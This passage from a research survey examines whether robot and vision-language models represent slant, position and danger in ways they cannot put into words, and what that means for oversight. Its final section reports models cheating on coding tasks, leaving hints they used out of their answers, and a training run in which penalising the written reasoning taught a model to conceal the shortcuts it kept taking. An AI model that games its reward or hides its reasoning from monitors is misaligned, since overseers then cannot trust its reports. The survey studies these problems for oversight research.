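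In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features whose activity changes at particular moments, such as when the robot grasps or releases an object. Switching off one of these features in OpenVLA lowered task success from 68 to 49 per cent on average, while switching off a random feature made almost no difference. In π0.5, switching off a single feature in the vision-language part had little effect, but switching off a highly ranked feature in the action expert usually made the robot fail almost every time. Smaller changes had milder effects. Amplifying one action-expert feature by half made the robot lift a bowl about 6 centimetres higher, but it still completed the task in all 30 trials.

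However, researchers can sometimes read a state easily from a model's activations without finding any effect on movement. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that explained 95 per cent of the variation in how much of a task π0.5 had left to do. The probe's estimate hardly changed when they named a different object in the instruction, so it was probably relying on how the scene looked. When they edited the activations to indicate more progress, the change disappeared by the next layer, and the robot did not move as it would later in the task. A probe for danger could have the same limitation.

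### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE feature's strength is a single number, but many properties a robot has to track need several numbers to describe. The gripper's position, for instance, has three coordinates. An SAE has to divide such a property among many features, each covering part of the range, and researchers then have to work out that those features belong together.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the single number with a short list, usually of three. An SAE feature with strength *z* and direction *d* adds *zd* to the activations. A three-dimensional feature adds

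*z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃

and its three numbers switch on and off together. The length of the list measures how strongly the feature is present. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3) both have length 5, so the feature is equally strong in both cases, but the two lists could stand for different positions of the gripper.

The researchers found a feature of this kind in π0.5 that varied with the gripper's position, although the model receives only the angles of the arm's joints. Another feature responded to containers in both pictures and written instructions, and distinguished between types of container. Editing such features at the noun in an instruction could make a robot pick up a different object from the one named. After these edits, the robot completed the task with the new object in 93 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 75 per cent when the researchers edited SAE features. SAE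 features did better in another test, in which the researchers changed where the robot seemed to see each object.

One would expect an analogue representation to vary smoothly with position, and a single direction can easily miss a feature like that. Danger might be similar, since it can depend on how close a blade is, how fast it is moving and who is near it. But having several dimensions does not make a feature nonconceptual, since the container feature also varies within a category and it responds to words. Beck's argument is about which comparisons a system can and cannot make, which the researchers did not test.

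One feature comes closer to representing value because it is active when the robot has failed to grasp an object and is trying again. The researchers trained a new copy of the model without learning from the parts of the training data where this feature was active, which were less than 1.4 per cent of the total. When someone closed the gripper too early, the new model took at least four times as long as the original to reopen it. The feature may represent a missed grasp only as a physical situation, but it is linked to a correction that the robot learned from demonstrations.

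### Videos of household accidents

Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for a response to danger itself. They tested three VLAs (VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA), using two versions of each that had been further trained on different sets of simulated tasks. They showed the models AI-generated videos of robots doing harm in the home, such as dropping a mug, causing a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. Of these videos, 1,200 came from RoboShackles and 306 from HomeSafe-Bench. The instruction was always "complete the household task".

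For each video, they compared frames near the moment when harm became visible with earlier, "calm" frames. Calm frames could include a hazard, such as a mug near the edge of a table, but not its consequences. The researchers recorded activations in the vision encoder, the vision-language part and the action head, and calculated a score they call transition surprise. This measures how unusual the change in activations is from one frame to the next, compared with the changes between calm frames:

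*Q* = √( Σ (*δ* − *μ*)² / (*σ*² + *e*) )

For each number in the activation vector, *δ* is its change per second, *μ* is the average change in calm frames and *σ* is how much those changes usually vary. The sum runs over all the numbers in the vector, and *e* is a tiny amount that prevents division by zero. Suppose a vector has two numbers, both with a *μ* of 0, and *σ* is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. If they change by 3 and 8 per second, the score is √(9/1 + 64/4), or 5, ignoring *e*. The researchers always took the calm averages from other videos, so they never scored a video against its own frames.

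In both collections and all six model versions, the score rose as the harm approached and peaked when the harm became visible. The action head responded less than the vision and language parts.

But the rise could have other causes. Calm frames come early in a video, and AI-generated videos tend to drift from their starting image. When Vo and Phung compared only frames from the same second, the rise before the harm disappeared in HomeSafe-Bench, although the peak remained. In RoboShackles the rise remained too, but movement in the videos increased in the same way. Accidents also involve a lot of movement and sudden changes in appearance, such as flames or spilled water. Controlling for these reduced the difference near the harm to about a third of its size in the vision and language parts. GR00T N1.7 was one clear exception, as its language part stayed unusually active after the harm even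 in comparisons matched for time, visual change and type of danger.

The word "surprise" can also mislead. The models processed each frame separately, with no memory of the previous one, so they could not have detected a change. The score compares a model's separate responses to consecutive frames. It could reflect a state that represents danger, if that state occurs in response to one frame but not the one before, but it could equally reflect a state that represents flames.

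To test movement, Vo and Phung estimated where the gripper and the harm were in a frame, rebuilt that arrangement in a simulator, and checked where the VLA's first proposed action would take the gripper. Their measure is

*R* = (starting distance − final distance) / length of the movement

where the distances are from the gripper to the harm. If the gripper starts 30 centimetres away, moves 5 centimetres and ends up 26 centimetres away, *R* is 4/5, or 0.8. They counted values above 0.5 as moving towards the harm and values below −0.5 as moving away from it. After they excluded scenes they could not reconstruct reliably, they had 815 frames from RoboShackles and 166 from HomeSafe-Bench. This removed most of the RoboShackles scenes in which a person gets hurt.

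In RoboShackles, all three VLAs mostly moved towards the harm. In HomeSafe-Bench, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA did too, but X-VLA moved towards the harm, away from it and sideways about equally often.

Vo and Phung point out that unusual activity is not the same as recognising danger. They also did not measure movement in calm frames, so they cannot say whether showing harm changed the movement. If a robot moved towards the same place in 90 per cent of calm frames but only 70 per cent of frames showing harm, it would be avoiding the harm to some extent, even though it usually still approached. Approaching can also be the right response, because a robot has to reach towards a burning stove to turn it off.

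### The same movement in safe and unsafe scenes

Robots can also complete a task in a dangerous way. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) describes one that lifted a pot while its arm passed through a heat hazard zone. A robot that fails to do something dangerous may just be clumsy. To separate caution from lack of skill, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each unsafe task with a safe one that needs nearly the same movement. For example, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. The objects and layout match, but the target and the wording of the instruction differ. The full set has 51 unsafe tasks involving fire, electricity, chemicals, food, privacy, property or injury.

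The main experiment used ten pairs and four VLAs, which the researchers trained further on safe demonstrations only. As the VLAs got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the unsafe ones. After training, the strongest model, π0, completed on average 36 per cent of safe tasks and 33 per cent of unsafe ones. In 61 per cent of unsafe attempts, it reached the point where harm was imminent, so many of its failures came from poor execution rather than caution. On a physical arm, with 100 trials per instruction, it completed 46 per cent of safe tasks and 40 per cent of unsafe ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby (a soft mannequin), the figures were 89 and 82 per cent.

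These robots were following instructions, and nothing in their further training had shown them how to refuse. The models may still have registered the hazards, but if so, this had little effect on what the robots did.

When Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the robot approached and then withdrew, π0's success rate on unsafe tasks fell from 33 to 4 per cent in simulation and from 40 to 0.4 per cent on the physical arm. Its success rate on safe tasks hardly changed. Most of the remaining failures in simulation involved tasks whose safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike, such as handing things to the baby. The robot may have learned to withdraw from particular objects or phrases rather than from danger in general.

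The researchers also tried adding a separate vision-language model as a judge that could stop the robot before it caused harm. The table shows how Qwen3-VL-32B, the larger of the two judges they tested, performed when given different information. The last column gives the sensitivity measure used earlier for the building inspector, calculated here from the two rates.

| What the judge received | Unsafe tasks flagged | Safe tasks flagged | *d′* |
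|---|---|---|---|
| Image and instruction | 83.3% | 13.8% | 2.1 |
| Instruction only | 91.6% | 25.0% | 2.1 |
| Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% | 0.4 |

With the image added to the instruction, the judge flagged fewer tasks of both kinds but was no better at telling them apart. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged every task when it had only the image. The image-only test is not a fair measure of how well the judges detect danger, because a picture of a power bank, a tray and a cooktop taken before the robot moves does not show whether it will use the tray or the cooktop.

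Given both the image and the instruction, the larger judge detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every property hazard, which include things like throwing away a wallet. Such a loss, like a theft, depends on facts about people that a picture may not show.

Chen and colleagues suggest that VLAs may keep some of vision-language models' knowledge about safety, but that training on actions suppresses or bypasses it. This is plausible, but the judges were separate models, so their success does not show that the VLAs had the same knowledge.

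### Do these robots grasp what a situation affords?

The psychologist James Gibson argued that animals perceive what their surroundings offer them, good or bad, and he called these possibilities affordances. A knife affords cutting, and a cliff edge affords falling. Affordances also depend on the animal, since whether it can climb a step depends on the length of its legs. On this view, danger is a bad affordance, and an animal could perceive it without a concept of danger.

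The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the related claim that an expert responds directly to what a situation calls for, without applying concepts to it. He thought that when something is slightly off, as when she stands too close to a painting to see it properly, she feels a tension and moves to relieve it. McDowell replied that a person's concepts can be at work in her skilled movements even when she is not reflecting.

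Neither Gibson nor Dreyfus wanted to explain such abilities through internal representations, so their views do not directly support nonconceptual content. Cussins, however, treated this kind of practical grasp as content. In his example, a police officer in London stopped him on his motorcycle and asked if he knew how fast he had been going. He knew his speed as a way of moving through the traffic, but not in miles per hour.

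If VLAs have this sort of grasp, they should adjust when a scene changes in a way that matters for the movement. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded activations in π0.5's action expert during one task, then substituted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 trials. The effect was much weaker in two of the other four VLAs they tested. On a physical arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres before replaying the activations. In all 50 trials, the gripper went to the old position and closed on air, or on another block if one was there.

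These activations therefore specify a place to go rather than an object to pick up. Without the substitution, the same robot went to the object's new position, so the experiment does not show that π0.5 normally ignores the scene. But Grant and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which moving the objects slightly, a change an expert would hardly notice, reduced the success of two other VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, to zero.

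The robots also adapt poorly to objects that need different handling. People lift heavier things more slowly. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made simulated containers heavier, as if they were full, and signalled this with words or a picture. Success rates fell. Three of the six VLAs changed how they moved, but in response to the new wording or appearance rather than the weight. The others lifted the containers much as before.

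Xu also trained probes to predict twelve properties of objects from the activations of seven VLAs. Fragility and mass were among the hardest to predict from activations at the words naming an object, and both were harder to predict there than in the vision-language models the VLAs came from. But both became slightly easier to predict from activations at the camera images after robot training. The models have some information about what can break, but fragility did not affect which objects they treated as similar.

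Imitation explains much of this. A policy that copies successful demonstrations learns a lot about what objects are good for, but little about what can go wrong. The feature for missed grasps shows that VLAs can learn to correct an error if the demonstrations include corrections. This is a little like the tension Dreyfus described, though the robot need not feel anything. Demonstrations of withdrawing from hazards had a similar effect in HazardArena. So these policies have part of the skill Gibson and Dreyfus described, but it is fragile and mostly concerns completing the task.

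### Movement and danger on the six tests

The table compares the gripper's position, which VLAs represent well, with danger.

| Test | Gripper position | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Probes read it accurately | Activations change when harm appears, partly because the picture changes |
| Use | Edits to related features change movement | Nobody has isolated a state to test |
| Grain | Varies smoothly | Untested |
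| Limited recombination | Untested | Untested |
| Independence from words | Probes work, but the models learned from language | Untested |
| Value | Does not concern value | Unusual activity may not concern harm |

VLAs probably have fine-grained, analogue-like representations of where the gripper is. It is less clear that these are nonconceptual, because nobody has tested whether they fail to recombine in the way Beck predicts. In one experiment, Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. This suggests that π0.5 may lack the concepts in the instruction, because someone who has them should be able to combine them with "not". But π0.5 may instead have learned to ignore that word, since robot demonstrations rarely include instructions about what not to do.

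To test whether a robot model registers danger, researchers first need to find an internal state that might represent it. They could train a probe on HazardArena's fire and electrical tasks, then test it on chemicals and injuries, which look different. Because the safe and unsafe instructions differ, the probe might detect only the wording, so they would also need scenes where only the image shows the danger, such as "hand over the cup" with either a cool drink or a boiling one. If the probe worked there, they could remove its direction from the model's activations and see whether the robot handed over the boiling cup faster.

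## How much of what a model sees can it put into words?

A vision-language model can describe a picture at length and still omit much of the information its vision encoder extracts. Researchers measure this gap by asking the model about a picture and comparing its answer with what a probe decodes from its activations. An internal state that varies in ways the model cannot report might be more fine-grained than the model's concepts, or independent of them.

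### Round numbers for a sloping surface

People can tell how steeply a surface slopes from its texture alone, because dots look smaller and flatter as the surface tilts away. They tend to underestimate the slope, but their estimates rise smoothly with it. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs could do the same. Each picture showed two flat, dotted surfaces that met in a fold, like an open book, with no shading or outline. The fold was either a ridge, pointing towards the viewer, or a valley, and the model had to give the slope in degrees.

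The models mostly answered with a few round numbers, such as 0, 45 or −45, whatever the picture showed. Rewording the question, explaining how slant distorts dots, or supplying four labelled examples made little difference. One small model, Moondream, copied the number −23 from a sample answer in its instructions.

Twelve other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, did little better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same answer, −45, for 301 of the 400 test pictures. The true slant accounted for at most 16 per cent of the variation in any model's answers, and 4 per cent on average. The GPT models gave more varied answers, but their errors were still large. These models were current in spring 2026, so later ones may do better.

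To find out whether the slant was registered inside the models, Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to the vectors that the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B passes to its language model. They looked for two quantities. Optical slant is what the change in texture conveys directly. Physical slant is the real tilt of the surface, which also depends on how wide the view is and which way the fold points:

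physical slant = optical slant − *s* × field of view / 4

Here *s* is 1 for a ridge and −1 for a valley. With an optical slant of 40 degrees and a field of view of 20 degrees, the surface tilts by 35 degrees for a ridge and 45 degrees for a valley.

The regression explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in optical slant and 82.8 per cent of the variation in physical slant. Optical slant was already easy to read after the encoder's first layer, so it may be little more than a measurement of texture. Physical slant became easier to read over roughly the first half of the encoder's layers, which suggests that the encoder computes something about the shape. In two other VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, the figure for physical slant was about 89 per cent.

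The contrast resembles the one in the analogue argument, between a perceptual state that varies by degrees and a judgement that sorts things into categories. But the models' accuracy was also near chance when Zhang and colleagues asked them only whether the fold was a ridge or a valley, although a probe could tell the two apart 96 per cent of the time. If the main problem were that words are too coarse for a continuous quantity, this question should have been easy. The models seem to have had trouble connecting these pictures with words at all.

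### Teaching a model to report slant

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B further on 2,000 pictures labelled with their slants. The table shows its answers to the 400 test pictures.

| Passes through the training pictures | Mean error | Different answers given | Uses of the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3° | 3 | 208 |
| 3 | 18.9° | 38 | 114 |
| 10 | 5.6° | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 4.7° | 171 | 10 |

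The model also learned to tell ridges from valleys, with 96.8 per cent accuracy. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that its answers still clustered. However, the test pictures contain only 200 different slants, so even a perfect model would give only 200 different answers, and this one gave nearly as many, 171. The training pictures cover the same slants with different dots, so the model may have learned a set of labels rather than a continuous scale. Testing it on slants between those in the training pictures would help to show which it learned.

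Zhang and colleagues speculate that the untrained model preferred round numbers because training on text gives a model no direct reason to make its numbers vary smoothly with what it sees. If the right answer is 42, a model that predicts words gets no automatic credit for answering 43 rather than 80. Round numbers are also common in text. Or the model may fall back on a default when a picture offers few cues, as people do when they judge distance without enough information. The researchers switched off each of the language model's 576 attention heads in turn, but this never produced graded answers.

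They doubt that the pictures were simply unfamiliar, because further training should then have largely fixed the problem. But the average error fell by about 90% after that training, so unfamiliarity is still a plausible part of the explanation.

### Where the information drops out

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the output of three successive stages of each model (the vision encoder, the projection and the language model) and compared the results with the model's written answers to multiple-choice questions. They also checked the probes with shuffled labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three older VLMs.

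| Model and task | Probe on vision encoder | Probe on projection | Probe on language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, everyday objects | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.3 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP, everyday objects | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, everyday objects | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, dog breeds | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |

BLIP-2 had the most striking gap for everyday objects, but it had no training in following instructions, so it may not have understood the questions. InstructBLIP, a version with that training, did much better, and LLaVA-NeXT had almost no gap. LLaVA-NeXT's trouble with dog breeds may also come from too little training on them, since they made up only 0.17 per cent of the LLaVA fine-tuning data.

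InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT also fail at different points. In InstructBLIP, a probe could still identify most everyday objects from the language model's output, but the model often did not name them. With dog breeds, the probe on LLaVA-NeXT's language model did poorly too, so the information had become hard to read before the model answered. But on questions about where objects were, the models' answers were more accurate than the earlier probes.

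The loss can also occur with much simpler pictures. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three vision encoders. The probes recovered the position of every point in a scatter plot with 100 per cent accuracy. Yet when LLaMA-3.2 listed the points' coordinates, its accuracy fell from 91 per cent for the simplest plots to 20 per cent for more crowded ones. Supplying the correct coordinates greatly improved its answers to questions about distances and averages. InternVL3 could list coordinates almost perfectly, so the loss is not inevitable.

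In Sperling's experiment with grids of characters, people seemed to be limited by how much they could report at once. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision became less accurate in crowded plots even when they had to give the position of only one point, so a limit on the length of the report cannot fully explain their loss of accuracy.

Correct coordinates made all three models worse at questions about overall patterns, such as how strongly two quantities were correlated. The models may have identified the pattern better from the picture than from a complete description of it, though a long list of numbers could also have been hard for them to process.

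In *Grid2Matrix* (2026), two VLMs had to transcribe the contents of a grid. Their accuracy collapsed as the grid grew, while a small network trained on the vision encoder's output stayed accurate on much larger grids.

The evidence from diagrams is weaker. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B which way an arrow pointed between two shapes, and whether a chain of arrows connected them. The model was right 53.9 per cent of the time on the first question and 55.9 per cent on the second, where guessing would give 50. Probes could read both properties, but the researchers counted any accuracy above chance as a success and reported the best position in each layer, which makes success more likely. For chains of arrows, probes on the question's words did only slightly better than chance.

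Yoshida and colleagues also replaced the activations at positions where the probes did well with an uninformative average. This lowered accuracy at naming a shape by up to 55.7 percentage points more than replacing random positions did, so the model does use the shape information in its activations. This test could show little about arrow direction, because the model's accuracy was already close to chance.

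Inside the language model, information about the picture can increase before it decreases. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examined the vectors that carry information from image patches to words. In LLaVA-OneVision, these vectors became more useful for outlining objects over roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, then much less useful.

They also asked the model which of two pictures matched the artistic style of a third. It answered 53.8 per cent of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing. When the researchers instead compared the model's own image vectors and chose the more similar picture, they were right about 81 per cent of the time. Of all the questions, 33.3 per cent were ones the model got wrong and the vectors got right, and only 6.0 per cent were the reverse.

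### Information that comes back, or was hardly there

Information that a probe can no longer read may still be in the model. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) showed VLMs grey pictures of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas. In two of three models, training as a VLM had made both the object and its typical colour harder to read from the vision encoder, but both became readable again later in the model. In mPLUG-Owl, this happened mainly in the component that connects the encoder to the language model. Chen and colleagues call the pattern "reformatting rather than removal".

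A language model can also make up for poor visual input. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, stopped image patches showing part of an animal, such as its tail, from exchanging information with the rest of the picture. They then translated the activations at those patches into the model's vocabulary and checked how highly the word "tail" ranked. When they blocked the exchange only in the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, the language model of LLaVA 13B made up for the loss almost completely. When they blocked it in the early layers too, the language model made up for much of the loss but not all of it, so some basic visual processing has to happen in the encoder.

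In a model that processes pictures and words in one network, the last layer's activations at the image positions do not affect the next word, as Yoshida and colleagues point out for Qwen3-VL. Zhang and colleagues found that slant was no longer readable from those positions in the last layer of Chameleon, a model of this kind, and concluded that the final step discards it. But by then the model could already have passed on whatever information it needed.

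How a question is asked also matters. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) found that asking a VLM for written reasoning often suppressed the immediate influence of spatial information on its answer, while prompts grounded in the picture preserved that influence.

In other cases, little information seems to be available at any stage. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined different objects in one picture, for example by putting one in the red channel, another in the green and a third in the blue. Probes identified objects by their position in the picture with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy, but reached at most 49 per cent for colour channels and 72 per cent for coarse versus fine detail. Instructions to attend to one of these harder cues had much less effect. At least part of the failure therefore happens before the model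 reports what it sees, although 49 per cent is far above the 1 in 16 that guessing would give.

The same study shows that words may be a poor way to reach information a model has. With the best prompts, two VLMs chose the foreground object in 55 and 68 per cent of pictures. When Gavrikov and colleagues added 32 learned vectors to the vision encoder's input, the figures rose to 98 and 99 per cent.

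Models can also describe a rule without following it. Given five examples in which the right answer was the word printed over a picture, the models named that rule in 74 to 100 per cent of their explanations but followed it in only 3 to 35 per cent of their answers.

### Does a probe get an unfair advantage?

Researchers train a probe on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, then compare it with a model that has had no practice at the question. The probe's success shows that the information can be extracted with training, not that the model can already extract it. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore say that probes give an "optimistic estimate" of what information is available. Similarly, if a scientist trained a program to read some fine detail of a scene from recordings of a person's visual cortex, this would not show that the person could use that detail in thought.

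The slant study allows a fairer comparison, because the probe and the fine-tuned model learned from the same 2,000 pictures. The fine-tuned model's verbal answers were off by 4.7 degrees on average, and the probe's estimates by 14.5. The probe was at a disadvantage because it worked from an average over the picture, which discards much of the information about where each dot is. Still, the result suggests that the original gap, between 48.3 degrees for the model's answers before fine-tuning and 14.5 for the probe, was partly due to a difference in training.

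Training does not always close the gap between what a model sees and what it can put into words. After training on up to 100,000 examples, the three models that Tartaglini and colleagues tested answered only 78 to 86 per cent of questions about plots correctly, though these questions also require arithmetic.

In the study of grey pictures, the gap between a model's accuracy and the best probe's depended on the model. Molmo named an object's typical colour correctly 44.5 per cent of the time, and the best probe identified it 42.7 per cent of the time. For PaliGemma, the figures were 4.1 and 43.2 per cent. PaliGemma's answers were less accurate than random guesses among the ten colours, so it may have failed to interpret the question.

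Some of the other evidence avoids the objection. Liu and colleagues compared the model's vectors for artistic style without training a classifier on that task, and Takishita and colleagues used the vocabulary the model already had. But researchers still chose which vectors to compare or which word to look for. The model may have no way to make that comparison when it answers a question.

### Unreported or nonconceptual?

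The success of fine-tuning suggests that a model can learn to bring slant under concepts. A nonconceptualist can accept this, because the claim is only that a perceptual state does not *require* the matching concepts. Probes could recover slant from the model before fine-tuning, so the encoder registered slant before the model could report it. Similarly, Peacocke's learner sees the shape of a pyramid before she has the concept *pyramid*.

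A conceptualist can reply that the model already had the concepts. Someone looking at red27 may have no concept of that exact shade, but a VLM can write "37 degrees" and use the phrase in a geometry problem. The model may just have failed to apply the concept to dotted surfaces. The encoder's activations would be the same either way, so the result still supports their independence from words, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the concept.

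The result also provides little evidence that the model used the information about slant. Before fine-tuning, the slant of the surface had hardly any effect on the model's answers, and nobody showed that it affected anything else the model did. The information in the encoder might therefore have been a by-product of processing texture. If so, it would not count as a representation on accounts that require the system to use it. The kitchen robot's pattern is a better candidate on those accounts, because the robot's arm slows as the pattern grows.

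Researchers could use a comparison task, either showing the model two folded surfaces and asking which is steeper, or showing it one surface and asking which of several others has the same slant. The second question is close to McDowell's *that shade*, since the model could answer by pointing to a sample. If the untrained model succeeded, it would have access to slant and would only have trouble expressing it in numbers. If it failed even with clear instructions and familiar textures, the language model probably couldn't access the information.

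Similar comparisons, between slants that differ by a little or a lot, could also test for the pattern Beck predicts for analogue states.

### Danger and pain

Most of these tasks concern shapes, positions and objects. The closest study about danger is *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), which examined how VLMs decide whether a situation is safe. It identifies "missed perceived hazards", cases in which a model judges a picture safe even though the study's test indicates that it perceived the hazard.

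The study also found a direction in the models' activations that separates safe from unsafe. The direction was nearly the same whether the danger came from a word or from part of the picture (cosine similarity 0.92). It was also distinct from the word the model was about to say. When the researchers reworded the question so that "No" meant safe, adding the original direction still pushed the verdict towards safe in all 65 pairs tested in Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 in Gemma-3. Because the direction is so general, it looks more like a concept of safety than a nonconceptual perception of danger.

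A probe at the position where the model forms its answer mostly agreed with the model's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong. So there was no sign at that position of a correct judgement the model failed to express. If a missed hazard leaves a trace, researchers would have to look for it earlier in the model, such as in the vision encoder.

VLMs can also make the opposite error and raise a false alarm. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies VLMs used to detect people at risk of being struck on construction sites. It attributes false alarms to associations between things that usually appear together. The researchers trained probes on 355 matched pairs of pictures to see whether Qwen2.5-VL encodes how the people and objects in each scene are related, and separately tested whether it uses that information.

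The nearest comparison for pain comes from text-only language models. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added a direction for pain to the activations of several models and asked them whether they noticed anything. The models did not report pain, although a probe on the activations just before the report could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98.2 per cent accuracy. In some trials, Llama-3.1-8B reported a change but did not call it pain.

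This is less like unreported pain than it may seem. The researchers added a different vector in each condition, so the probe may have detected which vector they added, regardless of what it meant to the model. A probe could also pick out the trials with a random vector.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a useful control for such experiments. The control applies an existing pain-decoding method to static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. These embeddings have no state that changes when someone is hurt. If the method can use them to separate sentences about pain from other sentences, its success with a language model may also come from associations between words.

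The slant experiment could be adapted to danger, with pictures of a knife at many distances from a hand. Researchers would train a probe and the model's verbal reports on the same human ratings of danger. They would also ask a copy of the model without this training which of two scenes is more dangerous. They would still need the controls from the value test, in case the probe or the reports tracked only distance.

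## What follows for oversight that relies on what models say?

People who oversee AI systems often rely on what the systems say. They may read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or have another model read it. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how GPT-4o read the reasoning of another language model, o3-mini, to catch it cheating on programming tasks. This could be far more effective than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs. Overseers can also ask a model to explain an answer it has given. Some robots write a short plan before they move, which a person can read and correct. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which human feedback on such plans raised a robot's success on its hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

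These methods can reveal a risk only if the risk gets into words.

### Three reasons a risk may go unmentioned

Suppose the kitchen robot slows down as the knife nears the child's hand, but its written plan mentions only the carrot it is about to slice. The robot's language model may have *no access* to the state that slows the arm, which could happen in a model like π0.5, whose action expert can draw on layers other than the one that produces words. Or the language model may have access to the information but only *coarse words* for it, so it writes "caution" whether the blade is 2 or 10 centimetres away. The remaining possibility is *omission*, in which the model could mention the danger but does not.

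If a state is nonconceptual, we would expect the model to have no access to it when producing words, or to have only coarse words for it. Neither problem proves that the state is nonconceptual, because a fully conceptual judgement could also be cut off from the part of the model that produces words, or be expressed vaguely. Omission is not evidence either way, since a model that could have mentioned the danger already has the concepts needed to mention it.

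| Reason | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| No access | The model cannot use the information in any answer, even to choose the more dangerous of two scenes |
| Coarse words | It chooses correctly between the two scenes but describes them in the same way |
| Omission | It mentions the danger when someone asks about it directly |

Researchers should run these tests before they train the model on the property in question, because the training could give the language model access it lacked.

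### A stop rule at 0.7

An example with invented numbers shows how coarse words can make oversight less reliable. Suppose the robot's network encodes risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and its language model outputs "safe" below 0.3, "caution" from 0.3 to just under 0.8, and "unsafe" at 0.8 or above. The owner wants the arm to stop whenever the risk is 0.7 or more. The table covers 1,000 moments of kitchen work.

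| Encoded risk | Moments | Report | Should the arm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 700 | Safe | No |
| 0.3 to just under 0.7 | 200 | Caution | No |
| 0.7 to just under 0.8 | 50 | Caution | Yes |
| 0.8 or more | 50 | Unsafe | Yes |

The arm should stop at 100 of these moments. If the owner stops it only when the report is "unsafe", it stops at 50 of them and keeps working through the other 50. If the owner also stops it at "caution", it stops at all 100, but also at 200 moments when it should have kept working. No rule based on the reports can stop the arm at all 100 moments and no others, because 0.69 and 0.79 are both reported as "caution".

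The reports also don't show changes over time. If the risk rises from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6 in a second, the model reports "caution" all three times, so someone who reads only the reports can't tell that the risk is rising and will probably reach 0.7 very soon.

Moving the upper boundary from 0.8 to 0.7 would fix this rule, but the owner might also want the arm to stop at 0.5 when a child is in the room and at 0.9 when the kitchen is empty. Three words have only two boundaries between them, so they can mark at most two thresholds.

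Asking a model for a number, such as "0.72", allows a finer answer than asking for a word, but it helps only if the number tracks the model's internal state. In the slant study, VLMs could write any number of degrees but gave a few round ones, even though a probe could read the slant from the vision encoder.

The example also assumes that the network's scale tracks danger. If the difference between 0.69 and 0.79 mostly reflects how shiny the blade is, the owner loses little by not hearing about it.

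### When the model had the words

Most research on whether models report their reasoning faithfully is about what they leave out. This research matters for oversight, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence that models have states they cannot describe.

In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the experiment is a clear example because the models could easily have described such simple hints.

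*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 newer models with public weights and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. These are omissions, because the model had just stated the influence. In 11.8 per cent, it mentioned the hint in neither place, and the figures alone cannot show why.

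Omission can develop during training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning reward without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that words to do with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore seems to have taught the model to stop mentioning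 something it was able to put into words.

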